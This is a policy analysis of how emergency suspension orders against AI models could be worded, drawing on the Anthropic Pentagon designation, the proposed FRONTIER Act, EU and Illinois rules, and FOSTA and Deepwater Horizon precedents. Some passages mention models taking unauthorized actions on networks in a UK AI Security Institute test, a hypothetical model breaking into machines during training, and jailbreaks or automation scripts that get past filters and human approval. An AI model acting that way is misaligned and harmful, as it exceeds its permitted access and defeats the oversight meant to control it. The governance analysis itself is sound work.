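In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, an American AI company, under supply chain security laws. The Pentagon had signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed.

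Officials then described the scope of the ban in three different ways, the broadest being the announcements in late February and early March. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

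The formal notice of March 4 was much narrower. It was a finding about the use of Anthropic's "products or services" in certain Pentagon purchases, as quoted in the company's court petition (Anthropic, 2026).

Government lawyers narrowed the ban again in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that they conceded contractors could use Claude for commercial work and work for other federal agencies. They also conceded that contractors could use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon prohibited it by some other means. A contractor that had taken the first announcement literally would have stopped all these uses.

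The designation didn't list models, so it applied to Claude Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic released it in June. This fit the government's stated reason, which concerned what Anthropic might do to any of its models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A list of current models would therefore have been a poor definition.

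The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found the designation under the first statute to be unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

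The appeals court had earlier refused to pause the designation while it heard the case. It described the cost as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description would not fit a suspension order that turned off software in thousands of hospitals.

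The judges disagreed most about what makes a company a supply-chain risk. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this language was about hostile governments and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor could now count as a supply-chain risk just for being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

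CCIA represents technology companies and has an interest in a narrow reading, but Henderson's objection would matter even more for a suspension. Anthropic lost Pentagon work but could still sell to everyone else. If a suspension statute let officials name a company on grounds as broad as these, they could stop all its products over a contract dispute. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials to identify a specific act by the company, such as hiding a dangerous model or failing to secure its weights, and to explain why stopping particular models would not be enough.

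## Can an order cover uses instead of models?

Officials can suspend one use of a model, and may not need to stop the whole model or company. Under such an order, Alder would keep selling Heron but would have to stop offering it for one purpose, to one group of users, or through one channel of access, such as the API.

The June directive was written as an order of this kind, because it barred only foreign nationals. In practice it shut out everyone, because Anthropic couldn't check who was foreign. An order against a use is narrower than an order against a model only if the developer can tell which requests it covers. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the barred group imprecisely as "non-U.S. citizens", although non-citizens with permanent residency could legally have kept their access.

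### Partial orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8(a)(3) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary suspend all or any part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access. An order could also depend on specified facts, such as whether a safeguard or security measure is in place.

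| Basis | Possible order against Heron | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Only vetted organizations may use it | Shared or resold accounts |
| Purpose | Nobody may use it to look for software flaws | Describing the task as something else |
| Channel | Alder must close the API but may keep the chat app | Software that types into the chat app |
| Safeguard | Alder may offer it only with a specified filter on | A jailbreak that gets past the filter |

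Purpose is the hardest of these to apply because Alder can see a request but not the reason for it. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal can both ask Heron to find flaws in the same records software. Alder has clearer evidence of accounts, connections and filter settings.

The bill would also help narrow broad orders. The Secretary would have to describe with "reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the danger. If only Heron's access to networks is dangerous, Alder could apply to have the rest of the order lifted so it could bring back the chat app.

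### Closing network access but keeping chat

Suppose officials fear that Heron would take unauthorized actions inside hospital networks, much as two models did on the internet in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Heron itself only produces text. To act on a network, it writes a command, separate software runs the command and returns the result, and Heron writes the next one. Officials could break this loop without turning off the model:

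> Alder must not offer Heron in any product that carries out Heron's commands on an outside network, unless a person has read and approved each command.

The chat app could continue, because a person reads its answers and decides what to do with them. The hospital software could still use Heron to summarize patients' notes. Alder's coding agent could keep working on an isolated computer, but a person would have to approve anything it did outside that computer. If a task included 3,000 commands that needed approval, at ten seconds each, someone would spend more than eight hours approving them. This would slow down honest customers as much as criminals.

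Some ordinary features, such as web browsing, are harder to classify. When Heron looks up a web page, it sends a request to an outside computer. Most requests are harmless, but a web address can carry stolen data or trigger an action on a badly designed site. The order could allow Heron to search a stored copy of the web instead.

The API leaves a bigger gap. A customer can rebuild the loop with a short program that runs Heron's answers as commands and puts the results in the next request. Alder's own product would only be exchanging text with the customer, so Alder could argue that it was complying. Officials could make Alder look for signs of automation, such as requests that arrive seconds apart and contain the output of commands. They could also close the API to everyone except vetted customers, but that would stop products the order would otherwise spare, such as the hospital software,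 until Alder had vetted their makers.

The order would also have to rule out approval by software. Otherwise a customer could write a script that clicks "yes" 3,000 times.

### Training, internal use and theft

Limits on customers do not address a danger that arises before a model has customers. Suppose Alder is training Heron's successor by letting it attempt tasks on computers connected to the internet, and the model starts breaking into other machines. The Secretary would have to restrict development, but a partial order could still work, for example by allowing training only on machines with no outside connection.

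Internal use needs its own wording, because an order limited to deployment would not cover use by Alder's own staff. The Secretary could restrict internal use by purpose, perhaps by forbidding Alder to use Heron for AI research. But Alder's engineers might use the same coding agent to fix the billing system and to improve the next model, and the Secretary could tell the two uses apart only from Alder's own records.

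Limits on use will not restrain someone who has stolen Heron's weights, or downloaded them after Alder published them, because the filters, account checks and approval steps are in the software around the model.

The bill is also weak on preventing theft. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", but the Secretary can suspend only development, deployment and internal use. Alder could stop running Heron and still leave the weights on a poorly protected server. The Secretary could forbid internal use until Alder secures the weights, which would put pressure on Alder if it wants to use Heron again. It would be simpler to let orders restrict storage too.

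### Therapy and wellness in Illinois

If an order defines the systems it covers by their use, companies can also try to escape it by describing the use differently. An Illinois law on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, shows how this might work. Since August 2025, it has barred companies from offering or advertising therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

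The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. "Improve" is broad, so an app that promises to reduce anxiety would probably meet the definition whatever its maker called it. But the Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". A company could argue that its chatbot is a self-help tool and has never claimed to offer therapy. It isn't clear whether a chatbot that responds to each user's problems counts as self-help material.

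There is some evidence of relabeling. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Earkick, a mental health app, had recently stopped using therapy and medical terms. Its website had called the chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care", but the report described no change to the product. The company had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches.

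This is one company, and the Illinois law may not have been the only reason for the change. Nevada and Utah had also passed laws on mental health chatbots that year. App makers also had an older reason to prefer the word "wellness", because the US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products as medical devices. Another company, Slingshot AI, had marketed its chatbot Ash as the first AI designed for therapy. It instead blocked users in Illinois and complained that the law banned Ash while leaving other chatbots unregulated.

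Slingshot had a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. The Associated Press noted that these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies don't market as therapy but which many people use for it. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and several universities classified 1.9 percent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. At about 18 billion messages a week, that is roughly 340 million. Many of those had nothing to do with therapy, but a specialized app with 100,000 users who each sent 50 messages a week would handle only 5 million.

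A definition that covers products used *mainly* for therapy would therefore include the small app and leave out ChatGPT. One that covers any product people use for therapy would include almost every chatbot. An order could avoid both results by restricting the activity itself. For example, it could require every chatbot to stop offering diagnoses without restricting the chatbots' other functions.

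### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies much more openly on the description given by the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Systems count as high-risk if they are intended for any of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The Act defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", judged from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents.

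High-risk systems may stay on the market if their providers meet extra duties, so these rules don't suspend them. The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer. They now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices follow on August 2, 2028. Because neither set of rules applies yet, it is too early to look for evidence that companies have relabeled products to escape them.

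Even an Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) allows this exemption if the provider intends the system to do one of four things, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act:

- perform "a narrow procedural task"
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
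- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment covered by Annex III

The 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it. National authorities can ask to see the reasons. The Commission had proposed dropping registration, but the European Union kept it in a simpler form, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

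Suppose Birch uses Heron to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then starts describing it as software that "prepares applications for review". Although that sounds like the fourth exemption, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is almost certainly profiling. This exception is useful because it depends on what the system does, whatever Birch calls it. Birch couldn't avoid the high-risk category by having a manager approve each ranking either. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk.

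Providers can also misclassify systems by mistake. In 2023, before lawmakers had settled the exemptions, the German organization appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act and found the classification unclear for about 40 percent of them.

Self-classification is tolerable when a mistake means that a company skips some paperwork until an authority notices, but in an emergency a mistake would leave the dangerous use running. An order could let Birch file a claim that its product is outside the definition, but keep the restricted function off until officials accept the claim. Officials would need a short deadline, perhaps three days, so that a slow review didn't keep a harmless product off.

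### Do terms of service take a system out?

Hacking can still be one of Heron's uses even if Alder's terms of service forbid it. If forbidding a use were enough to exclude it, an order about hacking would cover almost nobody, because most large AI companies' terms forbid hacking. Terms help Alder close the accounts of people who break them, but they are easy to write and don't stop Heron from answering a request.

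The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the simplest version of this argument. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar. The guidelines are still a draft and would not be binding.

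They also still depend mostly on what the provider writes. If Alder clearly excluded recruitment and every other high-risk use on its website and in its contracts and manuals, and never promoted those uses, it could probably keep Heron out of the high-risk category even if thousands of employers used it to choose staff. An employer that repurposed Heron this way could then take on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, Alder wouldn't have to help with the paperwork if it had clearly specified that Heron was not to be turned into a high-risk system. This may be a fair way to divide paperwork, but officials would struggle to enforce a suspension against thousands of employers they couldn't identify.

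The EU's newest prohibition would be a better model for a suspension order. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "nudification" apps as an example. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate this material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. A business that uses the system breaks the ban only if it does so to generate the material.

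Drafters could write the order against Heron the same way. It would cover any Alder product that the company promotes for breaking into networks, and any that ordinary users can repeatedly use for that purpose because its safeguards are unreliable. Alder couldn't avoid the order just by forbidding break-ins in its terms of service; it would need a filter that works. The hospital that uses Heron for its records wouldn't violate the order. Officials would still need to test whether a filter was reliable, and those tests have the same problems as any other measure of what a model can do.

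### Records of actual use

To find out how people use a product, officials can start with the company's own conduct. A regulator checking whether a "wellness" app was offering therapy could ask the company for its advertisements, the search terms it paid for, its instructions to the chatbot and its internal reports on why customers signed up. Inspectors could also open accounts and describe symptoms to see how the chatbot responds. None of these checks requires reading real users' conversations.

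Developers can also count sensitive uses automatically. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A regulator could require Alder to run similar software on a random sample of conversations and report only totals.

Rare uses require large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an attempted break-in, a random sample of *n* conversations contains none with probability

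(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

For 30,000 conversations, that is about 5 percent. Most flags could also be wrong, as in a broad search for Heron's descendants. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, there would be about ten false flags for every real attempt, so officials would need people to check some of the flags.

Network actions are much easier to count, because software can record each one without any assessment of what the user meant. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An order against Heron could require a log of the time, account, destination and command for each network action, and the name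 of the person who approved it. Drafters should avoid a weakness in the EU's logging rule. Because the rule applies only to high-risk systems, a provider that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk also escapes the duty to keep the logs that might expose the mistake.

Some records won't exist. Alder may have promised certain business customers that it will delete their requests immediately, and a hospital that runs Heron on its own computers may send Alder nothing. Officials could require such customers, as a condition of keeping the restricted function, to log network actions themselves and let an inspector see the logs.

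## What does a vague definition do to unrelated products?

A company that can't tell whether an order covers a harmless product will often switch it off to be safe. The decision depends mainly on the size of the penalty and how much the product earns.

### When it pays to withdraw

Suppose Alder's subtitle model earns $20,000 a day. A week after receiving an order against Heron, Alder retrained the subtitle model using some examples that Heron had written earlier. The order covers any new model trained "in substantial part" on Heron's outputs, and Alder's lawyers aren't sure whether those examples were a substantial part.

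*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted by the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of a violation. Let *p* be the probability that the order covers the subtitle model. If Alder expects the full penalty whenever it does, keeping the model on sale loses money on average when

*p* × $10,000,000 > $20,000

which means whenever *p* is above 0.2 percent. Even lawyers who were 99 percent sure that the model was outside the order would leave Alder with an expected penalty of $100,000 a day, five times what the model earns.

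A real company would probably tolerate more risk than this. The $10 million is a maximum, officials may never notice the subtitle model, and a judge may go easy on an honest mistake. The break-even probability depends on how much Alder expects to pay and how much the product earns:

| Daily earnings | Break-even if Alder expects the full penalty | Break-even if Alder expects a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
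| $1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| $500,000 | 5% | 50% |
| $5 million | 50% | Never pays to withdraw |

A vague definition can drive small products off the market while large ones keep running. A product that earned more than $10 million a day would stay profitable despite the fines, even if the order definitely covered it. The bill therefore also lets courts order compliance and makes willful violations a crime.

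The size of the company also matters, but in the other direction, so the most exposed product is a small one inside a rich company. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, Alder would risk $450 million to keep $900,000 in earnings. A startup with the same product and only $5 million can't lose more than that, so on money alone it would break even at an 18 percent chance of having to pay. Its founders might take the risk when Alder wouldn't.

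### Hosts, investors and insurers

The cloud company that runs the subtitle model might earn $500 a day from it. Once the company knows about the order, it could face the same maximum penalty as Alder, so its break-even probability is only 0.005 percent. It also knows much less than Alder about how the model was trained. It could reasonably decide to stop hosting all of Alder's recent models, even if Alder is willing to take the risk.

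Investors don't face the penalty, but they can lose what they put in. Suppose a new product costs $10 million to build and will return $12 million if it reaches the market. If an order might keep it off the market for good, investors break even when

(1 − *p*) × $12 million = $10 million

or when *p* is about 17 percent. They can also wait a few months to see how officials interpret the order. Waiting costs them little, but a startup may run out of money in the meantime.

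A vague definition can also make unrelated products harder to insure. An insurer can cover 1,000 companies that each have a 1 percent chance of losing $5 million, as long as the losses are unrelated. It would expect about ten claims, or $50 million, and would very rarely see more than twenty. But if every policy depends on how one court reads "in substantial part", there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 companies claim at once, for a total of $5 billion. An insurer would probably exclude that risk from its policies, and a hospital that requires its suppliers to have insurance might then drop those suppliers' products.

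Developers who give models away have the least reason to accept any risk of a penalty. A university that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from them, and it can't undo a mistaken release because other people will have copies. The July bill would rarely affect a university, since its orders bind frontier developers and those connected to them. But a statute with a looser definition of what it covers could lead a university to withhold a model before anyone asked it to.

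### A clear definition can still cover too much

A vague definition leaves companies unsure whether the order covers them, whereas an overbroad one clearly covers too many companies. A threshold based only on compute, for example, would be overbroad if it included the European Commission's weather model.

An overbroad definition does predictable damage if it is clear. Suppose there are 1,000 AI products on the market, and ten are dangerous. A clear definition that covers 200 products stops the ten and 190 others, and anyone can object to this before the order takes effect. A vague definition that a court would eventually apply only to the ten might stop 400, if the makers of the other 390 thought their risk was above the break-even point. Nobody could count those products in advance, because the number depends on what hundreds of lawyers advise.

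Better wording makes a definition less vague, but it would still cover a weather model that is plainly above the threshold. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on harmless models, but a suspension makes the product unavailable. Anthropic's shutdown for all customers in June had a third cause, the difficulty of checking nationality.

### Craigslist's personal ads

The best-known American example of product withdrawal under an unclear technology law involves the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which Congress passed on March 21, 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that running a website to "promote or facilitate" prostitution carried up to ten years in prison under the law. An aggravated violation, such as acting in reckless disregard of the fact that the site contributed to sex trafficking, carried up to 25 years.

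Craigslist closed its personal ads two days later, before the president had signed the law. Most people had used the section to look for dates. The company said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Posting a personal ad was free, so the company gave up little revenue to protect the whole business.

Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that Reddit, Google and Microsoft also closed certain services instead of trying to separate trafficking from consensual sexual content. Some sex workers went back to finding clients on the street, which is more dangerous.

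Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (GAO, 2021) that the Justice Department had brought one case under it by March 2021. The department explained that the law was fairly new and other criminal statutes had worked well. GAO found only one civil claim for damages, and it had failed. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, concluded that the law's practical consequences had "far outstripped" its legal effects.

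It's hard to say how much of this was due to FOSTA. Federal agents seized Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex, on April 6, five days before the law took effect. GAO attributes the later breakup of the market and the move of many sites overseas to both events. The seizure can't explain Craigslist's decision, though, because Craigslist closed its ads two weeks earlier.

FOSTA also weakened websites' immunity from lawsuits, so companies were responding to that change as well as to the unclear definition of the crime. In 2023 a federal appeals court read "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as something close to aiding and abetting, and rejected the claim that the law was too vague. Craigslist had closed the section five years earlier and didn't reopen it after the ruling.

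### Studies of apps, medical devices and AI

Larger studies show that products disappear after new technology rules, but most can't separate the effect of unclear wording from the cost of complying. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. Some developers may have been unsure what the law required, while others may have understood it and decided that compliance cost too much.

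Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) comes closer to measuring the effect of uncertainty itself. She compared pioneers, the first companies to seek American approval for a new type of medical device, with the companies that followed. Pioneers waited about seven months longer for approval, or 34 percent. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval times fell meaningfully once regulators published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers.

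The evidence on AI consists mostly of individual companies' decisions. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, still denied rights to people and companies based there. Meta was lobbying against European rules at the time, so its explanation may have been partly a bargaining tactic. Slingshot's decision to block its therapy chatbot in Illinois is better evidence of the effects of a fairly clear ban than of a vague one.

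These cases concern permanent rules, and companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR. A suspension may take effect overnight and lapse after 45 days. A company might withdraw a product more readily because the loss is temporary, or less readily because its customers have had no time to find a replacement. The studies don't show which effect would be larger.

### Fair notice

The constitutional rule against vague laws gives people notice of what a law forbids and keeps officials from deciding case by case whom to punish. Courts apply the rule most strictly when a law threatens prison or restricts speech, and are more lenient with business regulation.

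In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local rule that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Court reasoned in part that businesses can be expected to check the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. A vague suspension order would therefore be easier to defend if companies could quickly get an answer on whether it covered their products.

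Even a valid rule may be too unclear to support a penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals, but threw out a $25,000 fine because the company had no fair warning of that interpretation. By that reasoning, officials could tell Alder to stop selling the subtitle model, but might not be able to fine the company for selling it in the weeks before they explained what "in substantial part" meant.

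AI companies have begun to argue in court that laws are too vague. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, saying xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company appealed.

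In April xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. xAI alleges that the Act doesn't adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", according to Mealey's *xAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. A federal court paused enforcement, and a compromise bill proposed a new start date of January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Both challenges concern statutes that require disclosures or assessments. A company under a suspension order would have more to lose, and so a stronger claim that it needed clear notice.

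Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could struggle to make that claim in time. The only constitutional claims courts could hear before a final order are challenges to the section on emergency orders or to the Secretary's structure or authority, so a complaint about the wording of one order may not qualify. Alder could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supported the order, but a decision could take another 30 days. If the subtitle model stayed off for all 40 days, Alder would lose $800,000, which it wouldn't recover even if it won completely.

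### Drilling below 500 feet

A definition can also fail in court even when everyone understands it. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His department defined deepwater as water more than 500 feet deep and stopped work on 33 wells.

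The companies that sued weren't drilling those wells. The lead plaintiff, Hornbeck Offshore Services, ran supply ships and had contracts with nearly all the operators. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension on June 22 in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010). American courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

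Feldman couldn't find a reason for the 500-foot threshold. The department's safety report never mentioned 500 feet and seemed to treat 1,000 feet as the start of deep water. Outside experts had reviewed a draft that would have suspended only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. The government pointed out that drilling in more than 500 feet of water requires floating rigs, so the threshold corresponded to a type of equipment. But Feldman saw no evidence that the equipment became unreliable at that depth, or that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules.

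Salazar issued a new order on July 12. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) covered wells that used a blowout preventer (a stack of valves that can seal a well) either on the seabed or at the surface on a floating facility, regardless of depth. The memorandum explained that seabed preventers have more complicated controls and are harder to reach when they fail. It also reported unexpected problems with the preventers on the relief wells BP was drilling to stop the spill.

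This definition matched the danger much more closely, but it covered almost the same wells. Judge Leslie Southwick (2013), in a later appeal in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, described the two suspensions as the same "in scope and substance", with fuller reasons and more evidence for the second. Legal Planet's *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* (2010) argued that the new explanation answered Feldman's main objection and should survive in court. No court decided this, because Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12. The appeals court had also dismissed the government's appeal against Feldman's ruling as moot, so it never decided whether that ruling was correct.

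An order that suspended every model above 10^26 operations because Heron had broken into a hospital network could fail for the same reason as the 500-foot line. Officials would have to explain what the threshold had to do with the break-in. An order covering models that can run commands on outside networks without reliable safeguards would be easier to defend, because that definition would describe the cause of the danger.

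The drilling case also shows that companies may avoid an activity even when no order is in force. Six days after Feldman's ruling, an Interior official told industry representatives that the department intended to issue a second suspension. One representative took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. When the government asked the appeals court to restore the first suspension, the court refused, partly because there was no sign that drilling was about to resume.

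### Does vagueness stop evasion?

Vague wording has an advantage over a precise threshold. Nvidia could design a chip just below the export limits because it knew exactly where they were. If an order covered "models comparable to Heron", Alder couldn't be sure that any small change would take a model outside the order, so it might not try. The word "substantially" in the 1986 law on drug analogues serves the same purpose.

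But the break-even calculation suggests that vagueness deters the wrong companies. Suppose Alder makes a near-copy of Heron that earns $5 million a day and has a 40 percent chance of being covered by the order. The expected penalty is $4 million a day, so Alder keeps selling it. The subtitle model comes off the market even though it has only a 1 percent chance of being covered. The threat of prison might stop Alder from selling the near-copy, but a vaguer order makes it harder for prosecutors to prove a willful violation.

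Drafters can limit the vague part of the definition to deliberate evasion. An order could clearly list the models and modified copies it covers, then add any product that Alder launches or changes mainly to avoid the order. "Mainly" is still open to argument, but a company that hasn't launched or changed a product since the order has no reason to worry about that clause.

American tax law uses a similar standard. A 2010 statute disregards certain transactions that have no real economic effect or purpose apart from saving tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts, and 40 percent if not. A suspension statute could likewise reduce the penalty for a company that tells officials about a doubtful product before they find it, which would make honest companies less likely to withdraw.

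### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a set of conditions that guarantees a product is outside the order. For example, an order against Heron could exempt any model that cannot run commands and whose developer has records showing that it used none of Heron's outputs. A company that met these conditions would know it faced no risk of a penalty, however the rest of the order was interpreted.

Officials may not know enough to write such conditions during an emergency. In July 2010 Salazar considered letting deepwater drillers resume early if they met set criteria, but decided that too many questions about safety and spill response were unanswered. He also rejected the industry's list of supposedly lower-risk wells. It would be better for a regulator to publish basic safe harbors before any emergency, and for each order to list the ones that don't apply.

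Companies will design products to fit a safe harbor, which is fine if its conditions are based on what makes a system dangerous. If Alder removes a model's ability to run commands in order to qualify, the order has achieved its purpose. A condition based only on size would encourage companies to build more models like Kestrel, trained to fall just under the limit.

Cloud companies need a separate safe harbor because they can't investigate how every customer trained its model. Since 1998, US copyright law has protected websites that meet certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. An order could similarly penalize a cloud company only if it kept running a model after officials had identified that model to it.

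### Advance rulings

Alder could also ask officials whether the order covers the subtitle model. BIS, the export control agency, has 14 days under its rules to classify a product and 30 days to give an advisory opinion. Waiting that long would use up much of a 45-day order.

The number of requests would also be a problem. If 2,000 companies asked whether the order covered their products, and ten officials each decided two cases a day, the last company would wait 100 working days. Officials could shorten the queue by publishing each decision, with trade secrets removed, so that a ruling on one subtitling product settled the question for similar ones.

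Whether a product can stay on while its company waits for an answer matters more than the deadline for that answer. If the product has to stay off, a slow answer has nearly the same effect as a ban. If it may stay on, Alder could submit its near-copy of Heron and sell it until officials refused it. A sensible compromise would let a product run during the wait if its developer signs a statement of specific facts, such as what data it used and which tools the model can reach, and those facts indicate that the product is low-risk. Developers would face a separate penalty for false statements.

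Companies may still be reluctant to ask. The Justice Department offers to tell companies whether a planned payment would break the law against bribing foreign officials, and a favorable answer creates a presumption that the payment is legal, but it has issued fewer than 100 of these opinions since 1980. A company that fears an order would want a promise that officials won't use its question against it, or permission to ask anonymously through a lawyer.

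### Exempt lists and narrow first orders

Exempting whole activities is quicker than answering questions one by one. The July 2010 suspension did not apply to existing oil production, emergency drilling, work to abandon wells, or wells used to inject gas or dispose of waste. Salazar had rejected the industry's list as a whole but exempted disposal wells, which were on it. His department also sent a letter to each operator whose work it suspended, so operators didn't have to work out from a general notice whether they were covered.

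An order against Heron could exempt subtitles, spam filters and hospital record-keeping in the same way. Listing activities is fairer than listing companies, since large companies are better able to lobby for inclusion. The order should also state that a product's absence from the list doesn't mean it is covered. Otherwise the makers of unlisted products might take the omission as a warning and withdraw them.

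Officials can avoid much of the guessing by making the first order narrow. They could begin with Heron, its modified copies and the function that caused the danger, then add students as they find and test them. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Secretary amend an order to add a frontier model. The Secretary should amend the first order rather than issue another, because the bill bars a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different.

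A narrow order may leave a dangerous student model running for a few days. If officials already have evidence that such a model exists, the order should name it on the first day, or cover the student models most likely to share the dangerous ability until tests are finished. A general phrase such as "similar models" would be a poor substitute, because the dangerous model's owner might keep it running while the makers of harmless products turned theirs off.

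## How do current powers and bills combine these definitions?

The European Union can already make a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Several bills would create a similar power in the United States, but Congress has not passed any of them.

| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | In force |
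| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government | Danger from the model | Summary released in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval for release | Announced on December 3 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Before Congress since July |
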